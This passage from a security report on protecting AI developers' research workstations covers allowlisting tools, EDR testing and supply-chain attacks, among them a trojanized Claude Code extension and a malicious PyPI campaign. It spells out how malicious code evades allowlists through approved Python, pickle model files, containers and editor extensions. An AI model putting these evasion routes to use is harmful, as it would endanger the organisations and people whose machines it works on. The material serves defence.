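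App Control covers more kinds of code, but by default a policy restricts only code that runs in the kernel, including drivers. Administrators have to turn on another option to cover ordinary programs and scripts. App Control then also checks libraries as programs load them and limits what PowerShell and several other Windows script programs can do. The script limits work only if the interpreter is built to apply them, which is why Python needs separate treatment. Policies apply to the whole device, so people who share a workstation get the same rules.

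AppLocker is an older Windows tool that can set different rules for different users. It covers executables, some script types and installers, but not drivers. It can also check libraries, though this is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules*. Microsoft's *AppLocker* states that the tool is "not considered a defensible Windows security feature" and recommends App Control for robust protection against a threat. AppLocker still gets security fixes but no new features, according to Microsoft's comparison of the two. It is a reasonable addition to App Control on a shared machine, but a poor choice as the only barrier against a state operator.

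Anyone who can change the rules can approve any program, so the rules need protection too. App Control accepts unsigned policies by default, but administrators can require every change to be signed. This makes it harder for an intruder with administrator rights on one laptop to replace the policy.

### Why Linux coverage is weaker

Linux has several allowlisting tools, but none combines broad coverage with easy upkeep on a workstation whose software changes daily.

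The most practical Linux allowlisting tool is fapolicyd, a background service that ships with Red Hat Enterprise Linux. According to Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*, it automatically trusts files that the system's package manager installed, and its default policy requires programs, libraries and modules for interpreted languages to be trusted. However, Oracle's *About the Trust Database* says that administrators must add files to the trust database by hand if they come from Python's pip or JavaScript's npm, or if someone compiled them from source. Much of the software on a research machine is installed in one of these ways.

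By default, fapolicyd also doesn't check whether a trusted file has changed. If an intruder with sufficient rights altered the editor from the earlier example in place, fapolicyd could still let it run. It can be set to compare file sizes, which is fast but misses a replacement of the same size, or SHA-256 hashes, which is more secure but slows the machine. Red Hat presents both as options, while Oracle recommends against turning on integrity checks because they raise the risk of the system locking up.

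fapolicyd's design creates a risk of lock-ups, because other programs may be unable to open the files they need when it stops responding. ManKier's *fapolicyd*, a copy of the service's manual, warns that attaching a debugging tool to it can freeze the whole system. STIG Viewer's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a copy of a US Defense Department configuration standard, warns that fapolicyd doesn't distinguish between the separate file views that containers use and can cause problems when containers start. This affects routine work on research machines.

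The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is part of the Linux kernel. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* lists three functions: measurement, appraisal and audit. Measurement continues the TPM's record after start-up by adding the hashes of files as the system uses them, but it doesn't block anything. Appraisal compares a file with a stored hash or signature and, depending on the policy, refuses to open or run one that has changed. To use appraisal as a strict allowlist, an organisation needs a signature on every file it wants to run, but Linux distributions mostly sign packages and not the programs inside them.

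Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), another kernel feature, approves files by properties that can't change while the machine runs, such as whether they come from a sealed, read-only disk volume. The kernel verifies each block of such a volume when reading it, so the contents can't change unnoticed between the check and their use. IPE policies loaded after start-up must carry a signature the kernel trusts, which stops an intruder with administrator rights from loading a policy that allows everything.

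That is strong protection for a machine whose software rarely changes. The Linux kernel documentation page *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* recommends IPE for fixed-function devices such as network firewalls and describes its use in general-purpose computing as "a long-way off". Servers that hold model weights are closer to the fixed-function case, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only tested and signed code should run there. A researcher who compiles code and installs packages all day would need a new approved volume or file signature for each build or installation.

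In a mixed fleet, the same written policy protects some machines better than others. A Windows laptop can enforce a rule such as "only approved software may run" fairly closely, while a Linux workstation may check little more than where a file came from. If both machines hold keys to the same cluster, an intruder can get into the cluster by compromising only the weaker one.

### Why governments recommend it

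The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, includes application control in its Essential Eight, a short list of priority security measures. The US standards institute NIST also has a guide to it, Special Publication 800-167. The main argument for application control is that it blocks unfamiliar malware, which matters most against attackers who write new malware for each target, as state operators have the resources to do.

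Under the Australian requirements, which Microsoft has matched to its own products, an organisation must restrict executables, libraries, scripts and installers to an approved set even at maturity level one. Level two extends application control to internet-facing servers and adds Microsoft's recommended blocklist, and level three adds the remaining servers. AppLocker with its default library setting would fall short of level one.

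Allowlisting is easier in an ordinary office than on machine-learning research machines. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2022) published an example small-business configuration that relies on Microsoft's reputation service. The imagined business uses Microsoft 365 and web applications, so it needs no special rules for critical software. A machine-learning team would have to write many exceptions to use the same configuration.

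These recommendations rest on expert judgement about how attacks work, and a control's inclusion in a standard doesn't show how many intrusions it prevents. Norman and Koehler rate prevention of future attacks as "extremely high" for both bottom-up and top-down lists, but they gave that rating while describing the problem, before presenting their simulation. The simulation can't support the rating because it included no attackers and examined only how allowlisting affected an imaginary government agency's ability to adopt new software.

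To measure how enforcing an allowlist affects intrusions, researchers would have to compare similar groups of machines with and without enforcement, and account for any other controls introduced at the same time. A laboratory test can show whether a tool refuses an unapproved program, but not how much that helps an AI developer. The benefit depends on how many intruders need to start an unapproved program, and an intruder whose code runs inside an approved copy of Python doesn't need to start one.

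## Why do Python, packages and freshly compiled code slip past an allowlist?

An allowlist checks a program when it starts, but Python runs whatever code it is given. Once an organisation has approved Python, the allowlist can't distinguish a researcher's training script from a credential stealer written in Python, because both start the same interpreter, with the same hash and signature. The script is just a file that the interpreter opens and reads. Some interpreters, including many versions of Python, don't consult Windows before running a script. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* says that an organisation that allows one of these interpreters has "implicitly" allowed every script it runs.

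Python has its own functions for reading files and opening network connections, so a malicious script can, for example, copy an SSH key and send it away without starting another program for the allowlist to check. If the script downloads a separate implant and tries to start it, the allowlist will normally block the implant. A strict allowlist therefore limits an intruder's choice of tools but gives little protection against credential theft.

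Python shares this gap with Node.js, which runs JavaScript, and with the command shells on every operating system. On Windows, for example, App Control doesn't directly control batch files, though it does check the programs they start.

Stricter rules for Python help only a little. Administrators could use Santa's conditional rules, which check command-line arguments, to block certain ways of starting Python, but the arguments don't show which packages a script will import. Santa also has to re-evaluate these rules at every launch, and North Pole Security warns that this can slow a machine when the program starts often. Many research machines also have several copies of Python in folders the researcher can change. Attackers can target the tools that manage those copies too, as the intruders at Binance did when they replaced pyenv.

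### One package install, step by step

Many numerical packages for Python include a compiled extension, a part written in a language such as C++ for speed. Python's installer, pip, can often fetch the package ready-built, in a format known as a wheel. If no suitable wheel exists, pip builds the package from source on the researcher's machine:

1. The researcher starts pip, which runs inside Python.
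2. pip downloads the package and anything it depends on.
3. pip runs the package's build script, which is code from the package's author.
4. The build script starts a compiler and a linker, which write a shared library, a file of machine code that other programs load into themselves.
5. pip copies the library and the package's Python files into place.
6. The researcher's own script imports the package. Python loads the library and runs the package's Python files.

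The table compares Santa in Lockdown mode with an App Control policy that covers ordinary programs and scripts.

| Event | Santa | App Control |
|---|---|---|
| Python starts | Checks it and allows it | Checks it and allows it |
| The package arrives | No check | No check |
| The build script runs | No check | No check |
| The compiler starts | Checks it; allows it if approved | Checks it; allows it if approved |
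| Python loads the new library | No check | Checks it; blocks it unless a rule approves it |
| The package's Python files run | No check | No check |

Santa's gaps are partly deliberate. According to North Pole Security's *Known limitations*, the developers decided that controlling scripts wasn't worth the administrative work, and several applications rely on temporary scripts that Santa might break. According to Santa's code repository, other parts of macOS usually guard against hostile libraries as long as System Integrity Protection, which shields the system from tampering, is on. That defence fits Python poorly, because Python routinely loads other people's libraries.

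App Control is stricter about libraries. A newly compiled library has no signature or reputation, so the import fails until somebody approves the file. On Linux, fapolicyd's default policy would also block the library, along with the package's Python files. A researcher with a deadline will press for a broad exception, and the obvious ones are dangerous. For instance, making pip a trusted installer would in practice mean trusting Python and every program file it writes.

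A wheel skips steps 3 and 4, so none of the package's code has to run during installation. Malicious code in a wheel instead runs when the package is first imported.

Malware can also persist inside Python. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Island uncovered. The packages left behind a small file that ran the malware every time Python started, even after the victim had uninstalled the package. An allowlist that permits Python doesn't block this, because Python is the only program that starts. The malware then fetched more code from a web page that its operator could rewrite at any time, so nobody could tell from the package what the malware would do later.

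### Notebooks, model files and code built during a run

A notebook is a document that mixes text, results and cells of code, and many researchers spend most of the day in one. When a researcher runs a cell, the notebook sends the cell's code to a Python process that may have started that morning. The allowlist checked that process once, when it started, and doesn't check the hundreds of cells that follow, some of which may never exist as a script file. Opening a colleague's notebook doesn't normally run its code, but people who want to reproduce a result often run every cell without reading it.

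Model files can hold code as well as numbers. Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call other functions, including harmful ones. Loading an untrusted pickle file is therefore much like running an untrusted script. PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library in research, has long saved models in a format based on pickle. Newer versions accept only a restricted set of instructions by default, though users can turn the restriction off for older models. The safetensors format is a better choice for files from outside because it stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Some models also come with their own Python files, which the loading software runs if the user agrees.

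The campaign that Island found shows why a scan for suspicious scripts can miss this. One package, a working mail parser, contained a pickle file disguised as a configuration file. The code that loaded it was in a second package, which the attackers published from another account. A scanner that checked either package alone found nothing clearly malicious.

Some machine-learning software compiles new machine code while an experiment runs. PyTorch, for example, can speed up part of a model, sometimes by calling an ordinary compiler and loading the resulting library into Python. A change to the model can produce a library with a new hash. Hash rules written in advance won't cover that library, and publisher rules can't match it because it is unsigned. An allowlist has even less control over routines that run on the GPU, because Python passes them to the GPU driver and the operating system never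 launches them as programs.

Programs inside containers can also slip past an allowlist. On a Mac or Windows laptop, container software usually runs a small Linux virtual machine, and the container's programs start inside it. Santa can approve or block the software that runs the virtual machine, but it can't check the programs inside because macOS doesn't launch them. An approved container tool can therefore run thousands of unapproved programs. The container does provide some protection, since code inside it can normally read only the folders the researcher has shared with it. But a researcher who shares the whole home folder to save time, keys included, loses most of that protection.

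### Extensions inside an approved editor

An allowlist treats an editor extension as part of the approved editor that loads it. The extension can usually read whatever the researcher can. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes how several AI code editors recommended extensions that didn't exist in the registry they used, Open VSX. Anyone could have claimed the names and published malware under them. Koi published a placeholder for one of the missing extensions. The company sells protection against this kind of risk, and the attack it describes is hypothetical.

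On October 29, 2026, attackers used the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, to distribute altered copies of the extension for Anthropic's Claude Code. The marketplace served these copies for about 11 hours. *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the attackers had inserted 66 lines ahead of the legitimate code. An editor set to update automatically could have fetched the altered version without the user choosing it.

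The headline's "official" is misleading. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, states that Anthropic did not publish the altered copies and that the attack used no flaw in Anthropic's product. The copies were never on Open VSX, the marketplace's source of extensions. The attackers put them directly into the cache from which Cursor delivers extensions. They started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. They used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, found credentials in a few of them, and moved through Cursor's internal tools until they gained access to the cache.

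Cursor says at most 5,000 users may have received the malware. Its *Security notice*, from the day of the attack, explains that the extension added the attackers' SSH key to the machine, tried to open a remote connection that would survive a restart, and sent out details of the computer. Those details included the names, but not the values, of settings that often hold credentials. None of the actions it describes required an unfamiliar executable.

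Ordinary account permissions gave more protection than an allowlist could have. To log in remotely, the attackers needed the extension to turn on a system service, which takes administrator rights. On most Macs and Windows machines the extension didn't have those rights, so the attackers couldn't have logged in, though their key and start-up scripts were still there. A researcher whose account always has administrator rights would have had less protection.

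The first notice listed only version 2.1.313 as affected and reported no evidence that any other version was. The later statement added 2.1.312, so a security team that searched its laptops only on the first day could have missed some infections. Cursor also warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because the scripts it had left behind would keep running.

### Making the interpreter check first

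The most direct remedy is an interpreter that checks with the operating system before it runs a script. Some of Windows' own interpreters do this. Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* describes how PowerShell checks whether a policy is in force and whether it allows the file. PowerShell itself then enforces the result, running an unapproved script in a restricted mode that removes many of the language's more powerful features. The older Windows script programs block unapproved scripts entirely.

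The Windows log can record a script as "blocked" when the interpreter has only restricted it, so a "blocked" entry doesn't prove that nothing ran. For non-Microsoft interpreters such as Python, Microsoft advises asking the supplier whether the interpreter supports the check.

Linux now has a more general version, a request named AT_EXECVE_CHECK, which Salaün added (2024, *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*). It lets an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow a file to run, without running it. The aim is for a script to get the same result whether the user launches it directly or passes it to an interpreter. *Executability check*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives Python as an example of an interpreter that should use the request, because a Python script on a server can open any file the account can reach.

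The kernel only answers. Two settings tell the interpreter what to do with the answer, and they give four combinations:

| Script files that fail the check | Commands typed by a user | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run | The default, in which administrators can log the checks and prepare for a stricter setting |
| Refused | Run | Ordinary user sessions |
| Run | Refused | Services whose scripts the system verifies in another way |
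| Refused | Refused | System services that should run only trusted scripts |

The second combination is the only strict one that suits a research machine. It doesn't control code run in notebooks, because a cell reaches the interpreter as text, not as a file. Blocking typed commands as well would fix this but make notebooks unusable.

The check is also only as strong as the kernel's own rules. On an ordinary Linux workstation, a user can mark a file as executable with one command, and so can malware in that user's account. The check becomes strong only when something like IMA or IPE establishes which files are trustworthy, and the upkeep those require makes them a poor fit for research. An approved script may also read untrusted input and act on it. The kernel doesn't try to prevent this, and Salaün's note leaves it to script developers.

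Python 3.8, released in 2019, added audit hooks. A hook is a function that Python calls when certain events are about to happen, such as an import, a network connection or the loading of a pickle file. The hook can record the event or stop it. This lets defenders monitor activity inside the process, which launch checks don't cover. A security team could, for example, log every package that a research machine imports.

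Audit hooks are a weak barrier and are more realistically used for logging. They run in the same process as the code they watch, so a hostile compiled extension can interfere with them. They also cover only copies of Python that start with the hook in place, and a researcher may create a new copy for each project. An even harder problem is deciding which events to block, because a normal experiment may import 200 packages and open dozens of connections.

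### Trusting what a compiler writes

Freshly compiled programs cause the opposite problem, because the allowlist does check them and blocks them. To allow them, Santa has a special compiler rule, which administrators use to approve the last tool in the build process, usually the linker. When that tool finishes writing a program, Santa creates a rule that approves the new file for six months, on that machine only.

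Suppose a researcher builds a tool for converting datasets. Without the compiler rule, Santa in Lockdown mode blocks the tool, and blocks it again after each rebuild because the hash has changed. With the rule, Santa lets each new build run immediately. If the researcher sends the program to a colleague, Santa blocks it on the colleague's Mac because the approval exists only on the researcher's.

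The rule makes an allowlist bearable for people who write compiled code, and each approval applies to only one machine, so it can't spread across the fleet. But Santa approves the output because of the tool that wrote it, whatever the source code does. If a malicious package builds a program during installation, that program gets the same approval as the researcher's own work. Some Mac projects finish with Apple's signing tool, and North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* warns that a compiler rule for that tool could allow any program to run once someone has re-signed it. Administrators should write the rule for the linker instead where they can.

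### The TanStack incident at OpenAI

A launch check reveals little of what a package does, so much of the defence has to come before the download. OpenAI began to learn this from an attack that involved Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. Afterwards, it sped up work on several controls. It better protected the credentials in its automated build system, began configuring its package managers to block very new releases, and added software to check where new packages came from.

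OpenAI was still phasing in these controls when the worm of May 2026 arrived through TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Two employees' devices downloaded a newly released package that contained the malware, and the intruders stole credentials from repositories those employees could access. OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended login sessions, replaced every credential in those repositories and temporarily restricted code releases. It also hired an outside forensics firm. OpenAI found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no later access by the intruders.

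The signing certificates took longest to deal with. They covered OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows applications, and OpenAI lists its Android keys as affected too. It re-signed all its applications but waited until June 12, about a month after its announcement, to revoke the old Mac certificate, because revoking it at once might have led macOS to block legitimate copies. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with the platform companies to stop anyone from getting new software notarised under the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's automated check of software from outside its store, and macOS by default blocks a newly downloaded application that lacks it. A fake application would therefore have run only if the user overrode that block. OpenAI reviewed the software already notarised under the certificate and found nothing unexpected.

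OpenAI concluded that the missing package-manager settings would have prevented the download. This is its own judgement, but a credible one. A minimum-age rule blocks new releases without having to identify malware, and this release was new. OpenAI doesn't say what minimum age it had chosen or how old the package was.

The missing settings explain the infections better than the damage, which also depended on two employees' access to repositories containing the certificates used to sign the company's products. If those certificates had been kept in a separate signing service, the same two infections would probably not have forced every Mac user to update. The order of the rollout also mattered, and a company that introduces such settings in phases would benefit from starting with the people whose accounts can reach the most valuable repositories.

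### Mirrors and proof of origin

An internal mirror is an organisation's own copy of a public registry. Researchers install packages from the mirror, and the security team decides what goes into it. The team can scan packages before adding them and withdraw a bad one for everybody at once. The mirror's logs also show which machines downloaded a bad package, which saves a lot of searching during an incident.

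A package mirror that fetches anything researchers request will also pass along malware. If somebody must approve each package first, researchers will look for other sources, such as code repositories for packages and public collections for models. The mirror only works as a barrier if the network also blocks these direct routes, and coding agents that install software by themselves need the same restriction.

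Provenance checks test where a package came from. Usually, the system that builds a package signs a statement linking the finished file to a particular source repository and build. The installer or mirror can then reject a file whose statement is missing or doesn't match. A simpler safeguard is the lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package in a project. With hash checking on, the installer rejects any file that has changed since the project's author made the list.

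This kind of check can catch an attack like the one on Cursor's marketplace. The altered extension differed from the copy in Open VSX, so comparing their hashes would have exposed it, as long as the expected hash didn't come from the cache the attackers controlled.

They do much less against a package that was malicious from the start. In the PyPI campaign, the attackers wrote the packages themselves, so an accurate statement of origin would have led back to them. Provenance also doesn't help if intruders take over a legitimate project's build system, because the system will then issue genuine statements for harmful releases. Provenance is evidence of who built a package and from what, but someone still has to decide whether to trust that source.

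### How long should a new release wait?

A minimum-age rule makes the package manager ignore any release younger than a set limit and install the newest version that is old enough. The rule helps only when other people find and remove a malicious release before it reaches that age.

The three attacks above give quite different answers.

| Attack | Time before discovery or removal | Effect of a delay |
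|---|---|---|
| TanStack packages, May 2026 | OpenAI calls the package "newly observed" | OpenAI says its settings would have prevented the download |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | About 11 hours | One day would have been enough, if the clock started when the attackers swapped the files |
| PyPI campaign, from September 2026 | Up to ten weeks for the campaign as a whole | A week might not have been enough for the earlier packages |

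The condition in the second row matters because an age rule relies on the release date it reads. The attackers at Cursor placed their files in a cache under existing version numbers, so if an editor had taken the date from Open VSX, an altered copy could have seemed as old as the genuine one. An age rule and a hash check cover different failures, and a team needs both. The age rule must also cover extensions, which update through their own system rather than the package manager.

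The ten-week figure for the PyPI campaign is an upper limit on how long any one package went unnoticed. Island dates the campaign to September 25, and The Hacker News reported it on December 3, but the attackers released packages in four waves, and the latest version had appeared only that month. Still, the campaign shows how attackers can outlast a delay, because waiting exposes malware like this only if someone examines it under the right conditions. The malware stayed dormant unless the same Python process had already loaded another popular package, which is common in a developer's project but unlikely in a scanner that tests one package by itself. The packages were also small, working utilities that didn't imitate well-known names.

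A delay is therefore most useful against fast attacks that hit many victims at once, such as a worm, because these attract attention within hours or days. But a state operator who wants access to one AI developer can publish a useful package, keep its malicious code dormant, and wait until the package is older than any minimum age researchers would accept.

Waiting also creates a security risk, because the fix for a known flaw arrives as a new release. An organisation that holds every release for a week leaves its machines open to that flaw for a week, unless it lets urgent fixes through early. Somebody has to approve those exceptions quickly, or researchers will turn the rule off. For most packages, waiting a few days hardly affects a research project, and the TanStack case suggests that it can prevent a serious incident.

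Where the organisation enforces the delay matters as much as how long it lasts. A setting on each laptop protects only the laptops that have received it, and OpenAI's two infected devices had not. A package mirror that holds back new releases would cover every machine that installs through it, including those that don't have the setting yet.

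## How does endpoint detection work, and how often does it catch an intruder?

A malicious package that is old enough to pass the minimum-age rule can run inside an approved copy of Python, where an allowlist won't stop it. EDR records what programs do after they start, so it may still catch the package. Its success depends on both the software and the people who read its alerts.

### From an event to an isolated machine

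An EDR sensor is software that collects events on each machine. Sensors get most of their information from the kernel, because it handles every program start, file access and network connection. How they collect it differs between operating systems.

On Windows, the sensor usually includes a driver that runs in the kernel. Windows notifies the driver when a program starts, loads a library or changes the registry, a database of system settings. Separate filters report file operations and network connections. Windows can also pass the text of a PowerShell script to the security software before the script runs. Python doesn't use this feature by default, so the sensor may record that Python opened a script without receiving the code.

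On a Mac, the sensor runs outside the kernel as a program with special permission from Apple. It receives events through Apple's Endpoint Security interface, which Santa also uses to pause a launch, but for many events the interface only notifies the sensor and doesn't let it block the action. The sensor also needs permission to read the whole disk, which the management console can grant in advance. Without that permission, a Mac can appear in the inventory as protected while its sensor records very little.

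Many Linux sensors use eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. Others load a kernel module or read the kernel's audit log. A module has to match the kernel version, as a GPU driver does, so a researcher who installs a new kernel may leave the machine poorly monitored until the vendor supports it. Linux sensors have an advantage on research machines because they can record the programs inside containers, which share the machine's kernel. On a Mac or Windows laptop, containers run in a virtual machine that hides most of their activity from the sensor, as it does from Santa.

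Each record typically includes the time, the user, the program's hash and location, the command that started it, and the program that launched it (its parent). The EDR service uses the parent links to build a tree of events. An outgoing connection from Python means little by itself, but the tree might show that a document viewer started a shell, the shell started Python, and Python then contacted a server that no other machine in the company has used.

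The sensor has to evaluate some events itself as they happen, because it can only block an action before the action finishes. It sends many others to a central service, which can compare activity across machines and keep the records for weeks or months.

Endpoint detection is still largely based on rules, according to *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* by Virkud, Inam and colleagues. ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The study examined rules from three commercial products as they stood in October 2022. One rule flags email traffic on an unusual network port because a known malware family communicates that way. Some legitimate mail servers use the same port, so someone has to check each alert. Another looks for a Windows tool that can erase logs, with exceptions for harmless uses. If a rule causes too many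 false alarms, an organisation can rewrite it, lower its priority or turn it off.

Statistical models supplement the rules. A model can score an unfamiliar file by its resemblance to known malware, or flag behaviour that is unusual for a particular user. It may catch an attack that no rule describes, but analysts often find its alerts harder to explain than a rule's. Unusual behaviour is also a weaker sign of an attack on a machine where people try new things every day.

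When an alert arrives, an analyst examines the process tree, checks whether the same program has run elsewhere and may call the researcher. If the alert looks real, the analyst can stop the program, quarantine its files or isolate the machine. Isolation blocks every network connection except the one to the EDR service, so the intruder loses contact but the analyst can keep collecting evidence.

Isolating a laptop doesn't cancel credentials the intruder has already copied, or stop a job they have already started on the training cluster. The security team also has to revoke tokens, end login sessions and check the cluster.

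### Recording, alerting and blocking

Suppose an infected package copies a researcher's SSH key and tries to send it to a server. If the sensor blocks the connection, the key stays on the laptop. If the sensor only raises an alert, the key has probably been sent by the time an analyst reads the alert, but the organisation can replace the key before the intruder does much with it. If the sensor only records the connection, nobody will look at the record unless something else prompts an investigation. The sensor may also miss the copying, because ordinary work involves so many file reads that many products record only some of them.

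Vendors' claims often blur these outcomes. MITRE runs the best-known public tests of EDR products, in which its staff imitate real hacking groups. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, reanalysed four rounds of these tests, held between 2018 and 2022. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack. Those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of the 174 and raised alarms for 64, or 37% of the 174. Other vendors made similar claims. A whole step can count as detected if the product records just one part of it, even without raising an alarm.

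Rule counts can mislead in a similar way. Virkud and colleagues found that the three products had rules for 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Without the low-risk and medium-risk rules, which busy analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to about a quarter. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the products. Some of these happen outside the victim's machines, and rules for others would cause too many false alarms or require detailed knowledge of the customer's network. Full coverage is therefore unrealistic. A rule for one version of a technique may also miss another.

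### Why research work resembles an attack

Many of the events that EDR products look for are part of a normal day in machine-learning research.

| Event | Ordinary cause on a research machine | Possible cause in an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs that no other machine has | The researcher has just compiled it | An implant |
| A script starts a shell, which starts more programs | An experiment launcher or a coding agent | An intruder giving commands |
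| A program reads a file of cloud keys | The cloud provider's own tool is logging in | Credential theft |
| The machine logs in to dozens of others within minutes | A training job is starting on the cluster | Movement to other systems |
| Hundreds of gigabytes leave the machine | A dataset or saved model is going to storage | Theft |

The tests show how hard it is to separate these causes. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* notes that opening a Unix shell is one of the catalogue's techniques, although many users do it all day. Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025), a participant's account of the 2025 round, reports that the simulated attackers ran some of the same commands as the legitimate administrators. The attackers also used a popular code editor's remote-access feature, which many researchers use to work on a cluster. Sophos judged the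 commands worth investigating because of their context, such as a login from an outside address and the commands' rarity on that machine, though they might not be rare on a researcher's workstation.

Products do worst on the actions that look most ordinary. In the 2020 round, products recorded 43.7% of the steps in which attackers sent data out over a connection they were already using, and raised alarms for 22.6% of those recorded steps, or about one in ten of all such steps. In the 2022 round, only one of 30 products recorded the attackers packing stolen files into an archive, and it raised no alarm. Every product had recorded that technique two years earlier, when the attackers carried it out in another way. Shen and colleagues found much better results for actions with few innocent explanations, such as extracting passwords from the operating system's memory.

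The theft of passwords saved in a browser fell between these extremes. Many products missed it in the 2020 round, and only 54.2% of the detections came without a significant delay or a special change to the settings. This is a serious weakness on research machines, where a browser may be logged in to the code repository, the company chat and the cloud provider at once.

A security team that receives constant false alarms from researchers may exempt Python or a whole project folder from monitoring. That stops the alarms but also hides an intruder who works inside Python. Narrower exceptions are safer. For example, the team can exempt large uploads to the company's own storage but still get alerts for uploads to unknown servers. It can also exempt cluster logins from the job launcher but not from a newly installed editor extension.

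### How many alerts are real?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real intrusions are rare. A worked example shows how strong this effect is. The figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements from a real company:

- A company has 500 research machines, and each records 20,000 events a day, or 10 million a day in total.
- The product raises a false alarm for one harmless event in a million.
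- Intruders break in twice a year, and each intrusion produces 20 events that the product could flag.
- The product flags half of those events.

The false alarms come to ten a day, or 3,650 a year. The real alerts come to 2 × 20 × 0.5 = 20 a year. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

20 ÷ (20 + 3,650) = 0.5%, or about 1 in 184.

An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert needs 100 minutes a day, which is manageable. But there will be about 183 false alarms for every real alert, so the analyst may learn to dismiss alerts quickly.

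| Change to the example | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,650 | 20 | 1 in 184 |
| The product flags all 20 events in each intrusion | 3,650 | 40 | 1 in 92 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to one in 10 million | 365 | 20 | 1 in 19 |
| The false-alarm rate rises to one in 100,000 | 36,500 | 20 | 1 in 1,826 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the share of alerts that are real almost tenfold, while perfect detection only doubles it. The last row shows what could happen if the company used rules written for office laptops on its research machines. Analysts would get 100 false alarms a day and need nearly 17 hours to check them at ten minutes each.

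Combining related alerts into cases can help a great deal. If the original ten false alarms a day fell at random across the 500 machines, two would land on the same machine on the same day only about 33 times a year. A real intrusion would almost certainly produce at least two alerts if its 20 events happened on one machine in one day. An analyst who looked only at machines with two or more alerts in a day would see about 35 cases a year, and two of them, roughly 1 in 17, would be real.

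False alarms on research machines are correlated, though. A single experiment can start a shell, run a new program and log in to a dozen machines, so harmless work can produce a convincing chain of alerts. The method also fails against an intruder who spreads a few quiet actions over several months, as a patient state operator can. A fast credential thief may produce only one detectable event, too few to open a case under a two-alert rule.

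### What product tests show

*An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021), an early academic test, ran four scripted attacks against 11 leading EDR products. Each attack began with an email that led the victim to open a malicious file. The products failed to prevent or log most of the attacks. However, the researchers had designed the attacks to seem low-risk, and they tested without the firewalls and other defences a company would normally have. The test is best read as history, but a product can still, as the researchers warned, give an alert such a low severity that a busy team never opens it.

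MITRE tests more products and publishes results for each step. In the detection test, MITRE lets the attack run to the end and notes what each product records and flags. In the protection test, the products may block the attack. Shen and colleagues report that results varied widely across nine separate attacks in the 2022 round. Twenty-one of 22 products blocked each of the two easiest attacks to stop, while 12 of 22 blocked one that copied large amounts of system information, as administrators sometimes do. Some products stopped an attack at the first file, while others stopped it only after the attackers had collected information.

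Results were worst on Linux. Eight of the 30 participants in the 2022 round didn't support it, and of the 17 that took the Linux protection test, nine blocked the attack. The attack followed much the same pattern as attacks that most products had stopped on Windows. An AI developer whose researchers use Linux workstations should therefore ask vendors for separate Linux results.

The study also found no sign that any product used what had happened on one machine to protect another. Twenty-one products stopped one attack, but only 16 stopped the attackers when they later used the same tools in a similar way on another machine.

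The reanalysis could not measure false alarms, because MITRE didn't publish them for those rounds. A product that flagged everything would have scored very well. In 2024, MITRE added harmless activity to the test and began counting each product's alerts. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* quotes the manager of the tests, William Booth, as saying that some vendors had detected 100% of the attack but had a false-positive rate of 90%. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) says that the detection test included 20 harmless events. If MITRE calculated the rate from those events, a 90% rate means that the product flagged 18 of them. In a real company, the proportion of the product's alerts that are false could be much higher or lower than 90%.

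MITRE's 2024 round had 19 participants and was the first to include Macs. MITRE tested them with an imitation of North Korean malware. Booth said there was little public information about real attacks on Macs, which made a realistic test harder to build. The results for Macs are therefore based on less evidence than those for Windows, although many AI researchers use Macs.

Before the test, vendors receive a document that lists the techniques in scope, but MITRE doesn't reveal which of them it will use. In 2024 they also had a day after the detection test to change their settings and try again, before a protection test with new attacks. Forrester warns that some vendors turn on settings that would be unrealistic in a workplace. A vendor's specialists, prepared for a test and free of everyday distractions, probably get better results than a customer would against a state operator who attacks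 without notice.

In its latest evaluation, whose results came out in December 2025, MITRE (2025) imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state espionage group Mustang Panda, and included attacks on cloud services for the first time. The 11 participants were Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several of them again claimed 100% detection.

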